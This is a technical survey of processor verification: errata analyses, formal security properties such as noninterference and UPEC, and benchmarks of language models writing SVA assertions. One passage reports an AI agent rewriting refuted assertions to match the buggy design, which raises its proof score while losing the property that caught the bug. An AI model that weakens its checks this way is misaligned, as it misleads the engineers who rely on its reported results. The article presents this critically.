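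Other errata need a longer list of conditions. For the version of the same processors with standard Zen 5 cores, AMD (2025) describes erratum 1499, in which the processor wrongly reports that a program has left its code segment, the region of memory that its instructions must stay in. This can happen when:

- the system uses a memory model with separate segments, which is rare today
- a conditional branch stands at the very end of the segment
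- the instruction after the branch would be outside the segment
- the processor correctly predicts that the program will take the branch
- the branch leads to a place inside the segment

If each of the five conditions held independently in one random test out of a hundred, all five would coincide in one test out of ten billion. A proof that checks the branch instruction against the architecture would cover all five without anyone having to think of them, because the architecture already defines when a program has left its segment.

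Simulation teams measure coverage to rely less on luck, but *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors with language models, warns that even coverage near 100% doesn't guarantee a correct design. One of its examples is an erratum in AMD's Zen 3 processors. A write to memory that crosses a boundary between 4-kilobyte pages can fail to raise a debug exception, but only under rare internal timing conditions. A coverage report can show that tests included such writes without showing that any occurred under those conditions.

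### A database of 1,128 errata

The ETH Zurich researchers collected the latest errata list for each of the first twelve generations of Intel Core processors and for every AMD family since 2008. These contained 2,563 entries, many of them repeated from one list to the next. The researchers merged duplicates by comparing titles and inspecting the results by hand:

| Company | Entries | Distinct errata |
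|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2,057 | 743 |
| AMD | 506 | 385 |
| Total | 2,563 | 1,128 |

Errata totals can count the same erratum more than once. *ISAAC* reports over 2,600 errata for the two companies, which is close to the number of entries before duplicates are merged. AMD has separate EPYC 9005 lists for the standard and Zen 5c cores, and 35 of the 37 errata in the March 2025 standard-core list also appear in the July Zen 5c list.

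Two researchers then independently annotated every erratum, helped by a program that highlighted relevant phrases. They described each trigger, context and effect at three levels of detail. For example, the concrete trigger "write MSR 0x1A2 with value 0x5" belongs to the category of configuration writes, which belongs to the class of configuration changes. (MSRs, or model-specific registers, are a processor's control registers.) The middle level had 60 categories. The researchers initially agreed on more than 80% of their annotations and settled the rest in seven rounds of discussion. Each spent about 30 hours on the work.

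According to the project page of *RemembERR*, 49% of the errata need at least two different types of trigger. The true share may be higher, because a vague phrase like AMD's "internal timing conditions" could refer to any number of triggers. The most frequent triggers were configuration writes, changes of power state, and power throttling, in which the processor slows down to limit its power use.

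These triggers are hard to handle in formal verification. A sleep state affects many blocks at once, and a large chip has thousands of configuration settings. To keep a proof manageable, engineers often fix the settings or assume that the block stays awake. The proof then doesn't cover bugs that appear when the settings change or the block sleeps. Power saving also complicated the proofs for the Core i7's execution cluster.

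The recent lists are reasonably consistent with this account. Seven of the 82 errata involve sleep states, and many others appear only when software has enabled a particular feature.

The project page's claim about contexts is harder to accept. According to the page, over two-thirds of errata occur in virtual-machine guests (operating systems that share a machine with others) or require System Management Mode, a special mode for the computer's firmware. In the recent lists, only about nine of the 82 errata clearly concern guests, and System Management Mode appears in none of them. Changes in processors since 2022 probably don't explain so large a difference. The two-thirds may refer only to errata that specify a special context.

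The database contains no suggested workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's. The shares are higher in the newer lists, where Intel offers no workaround or advice for 26 of its 37 errata and AMD offers none for 22 of its 45. But the figures may not be comparable, since the researchers may have counted partial advice differently. Many of the newer errata without a workaround also only make a performance counter inaccurate.

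Some of the bugs in the database appear across eleven generations of processors. Only the first appearance of each bug is evidence of what verification missed, because the company knew about the bug once it had published the erratum. Later appearances show that the company reused the design and didn't consider the bug worth fixing.

### How a bug gets past formal verification

A company that uses formal verification can still ship a bug for at least six reasons. Errata lists don't identify the reason, but some entries allow a reasonable guess, and Intel's account of its Core i7 project gives two firm cases:

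| Reason | Example | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the property | Intel's cache counters count every event twice | Plausible |
| The proofs didn't cover the block | In the Core i7, two threads update a setting at once and one update gets lost | Confirmed by Intel's engineers |
| The proof was too shallow | An Intel counter goes wrong when a memory request takes more than 256 cycles | Possible |
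| An assumption was false | Intel's USB controller fails to recover when a device breaks the protocol | Possible |
| The specification was wrong | A Core i7 block followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong | Confirmed by Intel's engineers |
| The fault was physical | An Intel processor can hang when it wakes up at low temperature and voltage | Nearly certain |

The cache counter bug is a plausible example of a missing property because it isn't rare. Any test that compared a counter with a known number of events would have exposed it. Either nobody checked, or Intel found the bug and accepted it.

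The 256-cycle bug resembles the faulty counter in the arbiter example. The cause is probably an eight-bit counter, which overflows after 256 cycles, so a search bounded at 200 ticks couldn't have reached the fault. Again, Intel may never have run such a search on this counter.

In the USB erratum, a device incorrectly stops sending the credits that tell the controller it may transmit, and the connection doesn't recover properly. A proof that assumed the device behaved correctly would have missed this. Engineers sometimes make such assumptions on purpose. Erratum 1464 can leave a guest impossible to restart, but AMD expects no effect because it doesn't expect software to create the necessary conditions. Whether this is a bug depends on how the hardware is required to behave when software is badly written.

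Outsiders find it hard to tell when a specification is wrong. In AMD's erratum 1529, a status bit indicates that the processor supports a certain timeout for external memory, but the processor doesn't. If the register table contained the same wrong value as the chip, a register app would have proved the bit correct. Alternatively, the table may have described AMD's plans correctly, and the designers never built the feature. A specification can also omit something important. A processor that leaks secrets through its timing may still follow every published rule, which is one reason Spectre and Meltdown don't fit the usual definition of an erratum.

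Five of Intel's 37 errata concern voltages or the electrical timing of signals. In the table's example, the timing of internal wake-up signals may be wrong below 5°C if a supply voltage is also below 1.25 volts. In another, the voltage may rise too slowly when several cores wake at once. Model checking assumes correct timing, so it can't find either fault.

The Core i7 project is the only one here for which we know why each bug escaped. Most of the bugs its proofs missed came from incorrect specifications, and none came from a proof that was too shallow. This suggests that when a company invests heavily in proof, the specification becomes the weak point. But the sample is small, the team's methods were unusually mature, and its arithmetic proofs needed to cover only a few clock cycles.

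### How much can the lists prove?

These lists contain only the bugs that escaped, so their length doesn't show that formal verification works badly. *12 Fuzzing*, a lecture from an MIT hardware security course, cites an estimate of about 8,000 bugs designed into the first Pentium 4. If a few hundred of those reached customers, Intel removed over 95% of them before release. We still wouldn't know how many of the removed bugs Intel found by proof and how many by simulation.

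The length of a list also depends on how long people have used the chip. AMD's list for the Zen 5c cores grew by 19 errata between January and July 2025. The same MIT lecture gives 136 errata over four years for a Core i7 from 2012, or about three a month. Comparing a new chip's list with an old one's is therefore weak evidence of which company verified its design better.

The kinds of errata are more informative than their number. None of the 82 recent ones describes an adder, multiplier or divider that returns a wrong number. The closest is AMD's erratum 1566, in which adding to or subtracting from the stack pointer may give an incorrect result. The stack pointer is a register that holds the address of a program's most recent temporary data. The erratum's title places the fault in logic that tracks this register to keep instructions from waiting for one another, so a proof about the adder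 would probably have missed it. *ISAAC* gives a similar example from Intel's 12th-generation processors, in which the floating-point unit can save an incorrect data pointer, a bookkeeping error rather than a wrong calculation.

The lack of arithmetic errata is only modest evidence for formal verification. Both companies have applied proofs to arithmetic since the 1990s, so we should expect this result if the proofs work. But arithmetic is also easier to test than power management, because the correct answer is always known, and it makes up a small part of a modern chip.

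### Did Intel cut back on validation?

If a company reduced its verification effort, we might expect more errata a few years later, and people have long disputed whether this happened at Intel. *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, a blog post by a former engineer at a maker of Intel-compatible processors, describes two serious bugs from late that year. One let a guest virtual machine hang its host machine, and the other made computers lock up while running Prime95, a popular stress test. The post predicted more such bugs because processors were becoming more complex while Intel appeared to be putting less effort into validation.

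After the blog post appeared, an anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked in an Intel validation group until about mid-2014 said that the head of validation had addressed staff at a meeting in late 2013. According to the commenter, he or she told them that Intel took much longer over validation than its competitors and had to move on from the Pentium division bug. The commenter took this as a request to cut corners. Another anonymous commenter, who claimed to have left Intel's validation staff in 2013, called the account accurate. The blogger also heard that many formal verification specialists left Intel around then, possibly because they feared layoffs.

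None of this is confirmed. The blogger couldn't verify the story of the meeting with another personal source, and doubted whether the departures meant anything, because Apple was also hiring many people from Intel at higher pay. In 2021, Intel engineers still called comprehensive proofs standard practice for execution clusters. They have an interest in presenting their work well, but they made the claim under their own names. Both accounts could be true if Intel kept its arithmetic proofs and reduced its verification effort elsewhere.

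Later bugs don't settle the matter. A 2024 update to the post cites crashes in Intel's 13900K and 14900K processors, which a software company traced to a combination of motherboard settings, high clock rates and high power use. The blogger attributes the crashes to commercial pressure to test each chip less and run it closer to its physical limits. That may be right, but it concerns how Intel tests and configures finished chips, and proofs about the RTL would not have prevented the crashes.

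The post is more persuasive about why rare bugs matter more now. In 1994, Intel could argue that an ordinary user would almost never encounter the division bug by chance. That argument fails for a bug like the one that let a guest virtual machine hang its host, because an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the hang on purpose.

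## Can hardware security be specified formally?

A circuit can meet its specification in full and still give away a secret. Take a lock that compares an eight-digit guess with a stored code, one digit per clock tick. To save time, it stops at the first wrong digit. Its functional specification fits on one line:

```
assert property (done |-> match == (guess == secret));
```

This property holds for every guess and every code. But the lock answers after one tick if the first digit is wrong, after two if the first is right but the second is wrong, and so on. Someone who can time the answers can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 80 guesses instead of up to 100 million.

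A slower lock that always compares all eight digits satisfies the same property. To rule out the first lock, an engineer has to specify what an observer may learn.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the standard definition in 1982. As Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Let w be any sequence of commands, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. The second group must then see the same output in both cases:

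output(w) = output(purge(w))

In a circuit, the secret is usually a stored value rather than a command, so engineers change it instead of deleting it. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give this form:

for all p, s and s′: f(p, s) = f(p, s′)

Here p is the public input, s and s′ are any two values of the secret, and f is what the observer sees. If the circuit has memory, any two runs that have had the same public inputs up to a given tick must look the same to the observer at that tick.

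For the lock, p is the guess, s is the code and f is the time of the answer. The fast lock violates the formula because, with the guess 90000000, it answers after one tick if the code is 41421356 and after two if the code is 92718281.

### Why one run is not enough

An ordinary SVA property judges one run at a time, and no single run of the fast lock is suspicious. An answer after one tick might come from a lock that always takes one tick. Consider three simpler locks:

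| Lock | Time if the code starts with 9 | Time for other codes | Does the time reveal anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 tick | 1 tick | No |
| B | 2 ticks | 2 ticks | No |
| C | 1 tick | 2 ticks | Yes |

Every run of lock C is also a possible run of A or B. So the leaky lock, C, satisfies every single-run property that the safe locks, A and B, both satisfy.

An engineer could exclude C by requiring every answer to take exactly two ticks, but that would also exclude A, and a processor can't give every program the same running time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. Secure information flow is one of the paper's main examples.

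### Two copies of the same circuit

Model checkers can still handle noninterference if engineers join two copies of the design into one larger circuit. A single run of the joined circuit then contains two runs of the original. Both copies start in the same state except for their secrets:

```
assume property (start_1 == start_2 && guess_1 == guess_2);
assert property (done_1 == done_2);
```

For the fast lock, the tool can return the two codes above as a counterexample, because one copy finishes a tick before the other. The construction is like the miter from equivalence checking, except that it compares a design with itself. Using two copies doubles the number of storage bits, which squares the number of possible states.

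### Tracking where the secret goes

Information-flow tracking needs only one copy of the design. A tool gives every wire an extra bit, its taint, which is 1 if secret data may have influenced the wire. The tool then checks whether taint can reach anything the observer sees.

The simplest rule for a gate taints the output whenever any input is tainted. This is cheap but overcautious. If an AND gate has a secret input a and a public input b, and b is 0, the output is 0 whatever a is. A more exact rule takes the values into account. With aᵗ and bᵗ for the taints of the inputs, the taint of the output is:

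(aᵗ ∧ bᵗ) ∨ (aᵗ ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ bᵗ)

Taint-tracking rules that are exact for each gate can still produce false alarms when gates are combined. The expression (c ∧ d) ∧ (¬c ∧ d) is always 0, but if c is secret and d is 1, both halves depend on c, so the rule for the last gate marks its output as tainted.

If a different secret would have changed what the observer sees in a simulated run, taint reaches the observer in that run. One run therefore covers all alternative secrets, but only for the public inputs used in that run.

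Exact rules increased the largest version of BOOM, an open-source processor that executes instructions out of order, to 5.81 times its original size and made its simulation 144 times slower. Fan and colleagues start with crude rules and refine them only where they cause false alarms. Across six processors, this reduced the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times, with no more false alarms than the exact rules.

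### Exceptions

Strict noninterference would forbid many useful circuits. The lock has to reveal whether a guess is right, and that depends on the code. An encrypted message depends on the key by design. So the specification needs exceptions, each narrow enough that it doesn't allow a real leak.

For the lock, engineers can compare only codes that should give the same answer to the guess:

```
assume property ((guess_1 == secret_1) == (guess_2 == secret_2));
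```

The slow lock now passes even if the observer also sees `match`. The fast lock still fails, because it rejects 90000000 under both of the codes above but takes longer under one than the other. If the engineers had exempted the number of correct leading digits instead, the fast lock would pass.

Rushby's standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, but the header goes through a bypass because network switches have to read it. The rule is that plaintext may influence the network side only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to formalise such rules was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a theorem in a later repair was wrong too. Even a correct version would allow a bypass that copied the whole message, so engineers have to specify separately what the bypass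 may let through.

### Why Spectre and Meltdown escaped

To save time, modern processors start work before determining whether the program needs it or is allowed to do it. If the work proves unneeded or forbidden, they discard the results, and the registers and memory look as though it had never been done. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, and these traces affect how long later memory accesses take. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers made public in January 2018, use such traces to infer secret data.

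None of this violated the instruction set, which leaves timing to each chip's designers. *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a report on a talk by Intel's Eli Singerman, points out that the affected processors would have passed verification by even the most powerful formal tool. Their specifications described what a processor should do but not what it shouldn't.

Meltdown also exploited a gap in the functional specification. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* explains that a specification for loading data from memory typically requires the correct value if the program is allowed to read it, and allows any value if the access fails. A processor can therefore briefly pass on the forbidden data and still comply. Replacing that data with a dummy value would block this kind of leak.

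### Checking a processor against itself

Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018), in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, applied the two-copy construction to a whole processor. Their method, UPEC, gives both copies the same memory contents except for a secret in a protected location. In simplified form, the property is:

secret protected ∧ state₁ = state₂ implies state₁ = state₂ at every later tick

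The solver chooses the program, so engineers don't have to imagine an attack or guess which path the secret might take. It also chooses the starting state, so it can find problems within a few ticks that would take many ticks to reach from reset. As with induction, the team had to rule out impossible starting states, for example by assuming that the cache works correctly and that the operating system doesn't load the secret itself.

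If the copies differ only in registers that programs can't read, UPEC raises a propagation alert, which is a warning because the secret may never reach a register that they can. If the copies differ in registers that programs can read, or in when those registers change, UPEC raises a leakage alert.

The team tested UPEC on RocketChip, an open-source processor that executes instructions in order, and on two versions with deliberately inserted leaks:

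| Design | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, secret only in main memory | No alerts | 35 minutes |
| Original, secret also in the cache | 20 propagation alerts | 3 hours |
| Modified to avoid a delay in the cache | Leakage alert | 3 minutes |
| Modified to finish loading data after a forbidden access | Leakage alert | 18 minutes |

Further proofs showed that the 20 alerts were harmless, but the analysis took ten person-days. The modification in the third row changed only 17 of about 250,000 lines and made the processor faster. Both leaky versions passed all the functional tests supplied with the RISC-V framework. UPEC also found a real bug in the original that let privileged software change a memory-protection setting that should have stayed locked until the next restart.

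*MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) later extended UPEC to whole microcontrollers, and *VeriCHERI* (2024) extended it to CHERI, a memory-protection system. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) uses a variant of UPEC to identify the BOOM instructions whose timing depends on their data, which include branches, divisions and square roots. Some early proofs took over 20 hours. After the researchers switched to induction and treated the integer and floating-point pipelines separately, the proofs listed in the paper took five seconds each.

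### Contracts between hardware and software

UPEC protects a secret from programs that aren't allowed to read it. An encryption program has to compute with its key, so the processor alone can't keep the key from affecting the running time. If the program waits one second when a key bit is 0 and two seconds when it is 1, it leaks that bit on any hardware.

A leakage contract divides responsibility for security between hardware and software by adding to the instruction set a list of what each instruction may reveal. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) uses the example of a small processor whose divider takes 32 cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Under a suitable contract, every division reveals its divisor. A program can then safely divide a secret by 7, but not 7 by a secret.

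The hardware satisfies the contract if, for every program P and all secrets s and s′:

contract(P, s) = contract(P, s′) implies observed(P, s) = observed(P, s′)

The left side lists what the contract lets the program reveal, and the right side lists what an observer of the real chip sees. Programmers have to make sure the left side holds for their program. If they do, and the hardware satisfies the contract, the program doesn't leak its secrets to that observer.

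A contract can also overstate what the hardware leaks. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* that a contract under which every instruction reveals its inputs may be true of the hardware but is useless, because no program that processes a secret would count as safe under it. Their tool LeaSyn looks for the most precise contract it can prove. It proposes a contract based on test runs, searches for a leak the contract misses, and revises the contract until a full proof succeeds. It found contracts for six open-source processors in under 48 hours each. People still have to supply the list of possible leaks from which LeaSyn chooses. If the list includes "reveals the divisor" but not "reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1", LeaSyn can't find the more precise contract.

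### How far the proofs scale

The contract formula seems to require four machines: two simple ones that follow the instruction set and two copies of the real processor. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, removed the two simple machines by reading the same information from the instructions that the real processor completes. This works only if the processor executes instructions correctly, which engineers have to verify separately. The proofs for two secure designs hadn't finished after seven days with four machines, but the proof for the small out-of-order design took about two and a half hours with two.

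That design could keep only four instructions in progress at once. Real out-of-order processors often have room for more than a hundred, and the proof time grew exponentially with this number. On BOOM, the method found several leaks but couldn't prove that no others remained. Some of the leaks it found began with a memory access at an invalid address. An earlier version of UPEC for BOOM had missed these because the user had to specify what could make the processor start unnecessary work, and the developers had listed only wrongly predicted branches.

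Theorem proving avoids the search through states. In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that the timing of a pipelined processor with branch prediction and interrupts depends only on what its contract reveals. They combined this with a proof about an encryption program to get one theorem covering both hardware and software. The theorem rules out unknown timing leaks as well as known ones, but the processor has a minimal instruction set and runs a single thread.

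Lau and colleagues also show that a functional specification can permit leaks by leaving choices open. For example, it may let a processor take an interrupt now or one instruction later. A processor that took the interrupt immediately when a secret bit was 1, and later otherwise, would satisfy the specification but leak the bit. They therefore let the designer choose any rule for such decisions, as long as the rule depends only on public information.

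The designs of commercial processors are secret, so outsiders have to rely on testing. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues ran random programs on six Intel and AMD processors and looked for differences that a model of the expected leaks couldn't explain. In 88 machine-days they found four new leaks between programs, operating systems or virtual machines that should have been isolated. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar testing to open designs before manufacture.

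### How Intel found leaks with its existing proofs

Intel had an advantage that outside researchers lacked: formal specifications for every micro-operation in its execution cluster. But the cluster has no information about which data is secret, and the same wires carry secret and public data at different times. Bar Kama and Kaivola therefore treated everything except an operation's own inputs as secret. For each operation, some function F had to exist such that:

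result = F(inputs)

Intel's symbolic simulation runs the circuit on named symbols, so they could check which names appeared in the result without knowing F. Any name that didn't belong to one of the operation's inputs was suspicious.

If a specification defines the whole result, a functional proof already rules out such leaks. They can occur when the specification leaves part of a result undefined. Suppose a 16-bit operation leaves data in the upper half of an internal register. The next operation uses only eight bits, so the chip saves power by not updating the upper half. If the specification doesn't define the upper half of the second result, the old data can leave the cluster there without failing any functional check.

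The engineers examined about 2,000 micro-operations:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Result fully specified | 89.4% |
| Result partly or wholly unspecified, but no unexpected data found | 8.4% |
| Unexpected data possible | 2.2% |

The 2.2% is about 44 operations. The simulation also allowed impossible internal states, so a failed check didn't prove a leak, and the engineers traced the suspicious data by hand. In about two months they found several previously unknown ways for data to leak, and Intel dealt with them before the product was finished. The check examined data on the result buses, so it addressed the kind of gap behind Meltdown but not leaks through timing.

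### What the writer must know about the observer

Specifying security is much less routine than specifying arithmetic. In 2019, Singerman said that Intel had only just started to use formal methods for processor security. Fan and colleagues report that companies use information-flow tracking, but mostly in simulation. According to Reineke, contract proofs can't yet handle complex commercial processors. Intel, RISC-V and Arm now offer a narrower guarantee by identifying instructions whose timing doesn't depend on their data. Reineke considers it an open question how to state these guarantees precisely as contracts, partly because they don't exclude timing differences caused by speculative execution.

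The property is short and much the same for every design. The hard part is mostly deciding which data is secret, what the circuit may reveal, and what the observer can see. Reineke distinguishes observers who measure a program's total running time, perhaps over a network, from those who share the machine and probe its cache and those who follow the execution continuously. A proof against a more powerful observer also covers weaker ones, but requiring it may rule out designs that are safe in practice. If UPEC had treated every internal register as visible, it would have rejected the original RocketChip over its 20 harmless alerts.

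For the two locks, the answer depends on the observer:

| What the observer sees | Fast lock | Slow lock |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the guess is right | Safe | Safe |
| When the answer arrives | Leaks the code | Safe |
| Power consumption at each tick | Leaks the code | May leak the code |

Engineers must foresee where someone might look for a secret, but not how it will travel through the circuit, which is an advantage over listing known attacks. Lau and colleagues exclude power consumption from their theorem, and Tan and colleagues exclude it from their checks. If the engineers who specify the slow lock never think of power, their assertion will compare only `done` and `match`, and the proof will succeed even if power consumption reveals the secret.

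## Can AI write the specifications?

In the methods described so far, a person had to state what a block should do, or had already stated it for another purpose. Language models can now draft such statements within minutes. Most drafts compile and many are true of a correct design, but in most experiments the drafts miss more than half of the bugs. Someone also has to check that the drafts express what the architects wanted.

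### From a document to a property

Researchers give a language model a design's written specification, its RTL or both, and ask it for properties in SVA. A formal tool then tries to prove each one. Suppose that, according to the arbiter's documentation, every waiting client is guaranteed access within four cycles. The model has to work out that access means `g1` or `g2`, that the wait begins when the request rises, and whether the cycle in which it rises counts as one of the four.

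A model that sees only the specification often has to guess signal names. When Mali and Karfa had a model write 20 assertions from an adder's specification, four used a signal, `tmp`, that did not exist in the RTL. Showing the model the RTL solves this problem but creates a worse one, because the RTL may contain the bugs that the assertions should catch.

Some studies give the model one precise sentence to translate instead of the document. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) notes that this leaves out the harder task of identifying which properties a design needs.

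### Four ways to grade a property

Suppose an engineer would have written p5 below for client 1, and a model writes one of the others:

```
p1: assert property ($rose(r1) |-> ##[1:4 g1);   // missing bracket
p2: assert property ($rose(r1) |=> g1);
p3: assert property (!$isunknown(clk));
p4: assert property ($rose(r1) |-> ##[1:8] g1);
p5: assert property ($rose(r1) |-> ##[1:4] g1);
```

The weakest test is whether the property compiles, and p1 fails it. A stronger test is whether a formal tool can prove the property on a design known to be correct. p2 fails this test because it requires a grant on the next tick, when client 2 may still hold the token.

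p3 passes both tests and is useless. It requires the clock to have a known value, but the tool checks it only at moments when the clock rises, and a clock that has just risen has a known value. Even an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it. A language model really did write a property like this, as Imperial and Zheng (2026) report in *SpecAlign*.

A third test compares the draft with an expert's property by checking whether each implies the other. Any arbiter that satisfies p5 also satisfies p4, but p4 allows a grant after six ticks, so p4 is too weak. The fourth test plants bugs in the correct design and checks whether the property then fails. If each client keeps the token for six ticks instead of one, client 1 may have to wait seven ticks for its grant. Only p5 catches this bug. The result depends on which bugs the researchers plant.

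All but the first of these tests need a correct design or an expert's answer, and a team verifying a new block has neither. Imperial and Zheng therefore had GPT-5 compare properties directly with the document. The formal tool had proved 152 of them on a trusted design. GPT-5 classified 46 of these as contradicting the document and another 51 as neither supported nor contradicted by it. These numbers are rough because GPT-5 also approved 23 properties that failed on the trusted design, and Imperial and Zheng treat those approvals as errors.

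### What the benchmarks found

Early benchmarks relied mainly on the first two tests. According to Zheng and colleagues, AssertionBench contains 100 open-source designs, and FVEval combines 79 properties written by experts, 300 written by machine and 192 synthetic designs. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) lists the original FVEval scores for the synthetic designs. GPT-4o's first attempt succeeded on 10% of the pipelines and 37% of the state machines. With five attempts, it succeeded at least once on 43% of the pipelines and 90% of the state machines.

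Getting assertions to compile is no longer much of an obstacle. *STELLAR* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) gave models the RTL to be verified, along with similar pieces of RTL and their existing assertions. With five such examples, the share of GPT-4o mini's assertions that compiled rose from 85% to 99.8%. *STELLAR* also measured how closely the text of the assertions matched that of reference assertions. A high score on this measure is weak evidence that the meaning is right, because p4 and p5 mean different things but differ by a single character.

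In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each model precise descriptions of individual properties from a company's private collection. A tool then checked formally whether each property the model wrote was equivalent to the original. Of the properties that compiled, the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65% right at the second of four levels of complexity and 45% at the highest. A small model trained on about 72,000 examples got 89% and 62% on the same measure. At the highest level, a quarter of the small model's properties did not compile, so fewer than half of its answers were usable. Its training examples also came from the same collection as the test, so it may do worse on another company's properties.

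Starting from a whole document is harder. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, collected 83 open-source designs with their specifications and planted 20 separate bugs in each. The models saw only the specification:

| Model | Compiled | Proved, of those that compiled (average per design) | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% |
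| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 13 of 22 | 9.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.2% | 5 of 13 | 5.1% |

GPT-5.2 typically wrote 22 true properties about a design and caught two of its 20 bugs. Its properties had some connection to 62% of the design, but the proofs used only 22% of it, which suggests that many of the properties were shallow. Merging the properties from three runs helped every model, though the best result, from Gemini, was still only 18.5%.

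*ChatSVA* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) reports a much higher figure. Its system turns the document into a verification plan, then a list of features, then individual checks, and finally SVA. On 24 designs it wrote about 140 properties each. Of those that compiled, 96% were correct, and the system scored 82.5% for catching bugs. GPT-4o scored 4.2% by itself and 20.8% when it followed the same steps, so most of the gain came from models trained specially for those steps. But 4.2% is one in 24, which suggests that the test had only one bug per design. That would make the score hard to compare with one based on 20 bugs per design.

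### Properties that certify the bug

A property derived from faulty RTL can certify the fault, as with Mali and Karfa's adder that ignores the incoming carry. A model that reads its code may write:

```
assert property (cout == (a && b));
```

A correct adder violates this when a is 1, b is 0 and the incoming carry is 1. Mali and Karfa had a model write 14 assertions from the faulty RTL and then checked them on the correct adder. Only five held. A team with only the faulty adder couldn't run that check.

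Agents that run the formal tool themselves can cause the same problem in another way. Mashnoor and colleagues built an agent that looks up signals in the RTL, writes a property, checks it with the formal tool Jasper, and revises it for up to three rounds if Jasper reports an error or a counterexample. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, the share of properties that Jasper proved rose from 43% to 82%. But the revisions include changing a property's conditions "to match observed behavior". Suppose such an agent writes p5 for the arbiter with the six-tick bug. Jasper returns a counterexample, the agent changes the 4 to an 8, and Jasper proves the revised property, which raises the agent's score but leaves the team without the property that found the bug.

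The agent was much better at repairing syntax than meaning. It fixed 59% of the syntax failures, but fully recovered in only 20 of the 101 cases where Jasper had refuted a property. When a design may contain bugs, an engineer should see the refuted properties first.

One remedy is to withhold the RTL from the model, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues do to avoid what they call "verification contamination". The evidence is mixed on whether showing the model the RTL does more harm than good. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with RTL containing five bugs, it caught more of the bugs in some designs, including a cipher and a signal-processing block. It caught fewer in larger designs, such as a small processor, apparently because it followed what the code did.

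### Results from recent frontier models

As a compromise, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (*Verify the Verifier*, 2026) let the RTL supply signal names and the conditions under which a requirement applies, but the requirement itself must come from the document. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for bugs that a block's own simulation tests had missed. To create such bugs, they planted faults in four blocks of the open-source chip OpenTitan and kept 68 that changed a block's outputs during the tests without making any test fail.

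Without seeing the RTL, the model first read the documentation and a record of every signal during the tests, and listed whatever seemed to contradict the documentation. It then wrote assertions based on that list, and Jasper checked them. The researchers counted a bug as confirmed if an assertion failed on the faulty block and held, non-vacuously, on the original.

The model identified 55 of the 68 bugs, and its assertions confirmed 41. With only the documentation and signal names, its assertions confirmed 11, or 16%. That is not far above the older models' scores in Wu's test, although these bugs were probably harder because they had already survived testing. Most of the improvement came from the test records, which pointed the model to behaviour that had gone wrong.

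Of the 167 assertions that reached Jasper, 71 caught a bug and 86 failed even on the original block. Most of the 86 had a basis in the documentation. For example, the documentation of OpenTitan's pattern generator compares disabling a channel to a reset, but in the RTL a channel disabled in the middle of a pattern stays active. This disagreement caused all 31 of the failed assertions for that block. When the researchers ran the model on the four original blocks, it reported nine anomalies, all of them real contradictions between the documentation and the RTL.

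The experiment counts those 31 assertions as wrong because it treats the original RTL as correct. If the designers intended a reset, the assertions are right and OpenTitan has a bug. Neither Jasper nor the model can determine what the designers intended. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues accept that a real project has no bug-free version to compare with, so an engineer would have to review every failing assertion and decide whether it reveals a bug or is wrong.

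Results were less favourable on a broader test. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a complete simulation testbench from a document, without access to the RTL. This involves no SVA proofs, but the agent still has to work out what the design should do. To succeed, a testbench had to accept the correct design, exercise enough of it, detect planted bugs and predict its outputs exactly. The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 of 95 tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. Qian and colleagues traced many failures to the incomplete lists of features and tests that the agents drew up in the first steps. The agents' main weakness may therefore be deciding what to check.

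### AI in verification teams

The industry survey's figure of 82.8% for AI use beyond the pilot stage is weak evidence that AI can write specifications. The survey counted older machine learning and optimisation methods as AI, and the leading uses were finding the causes of failures, generating tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage. Only 9.0% of participants described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work. According to Verification Academy, the main barriers did not include cost; they were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results.

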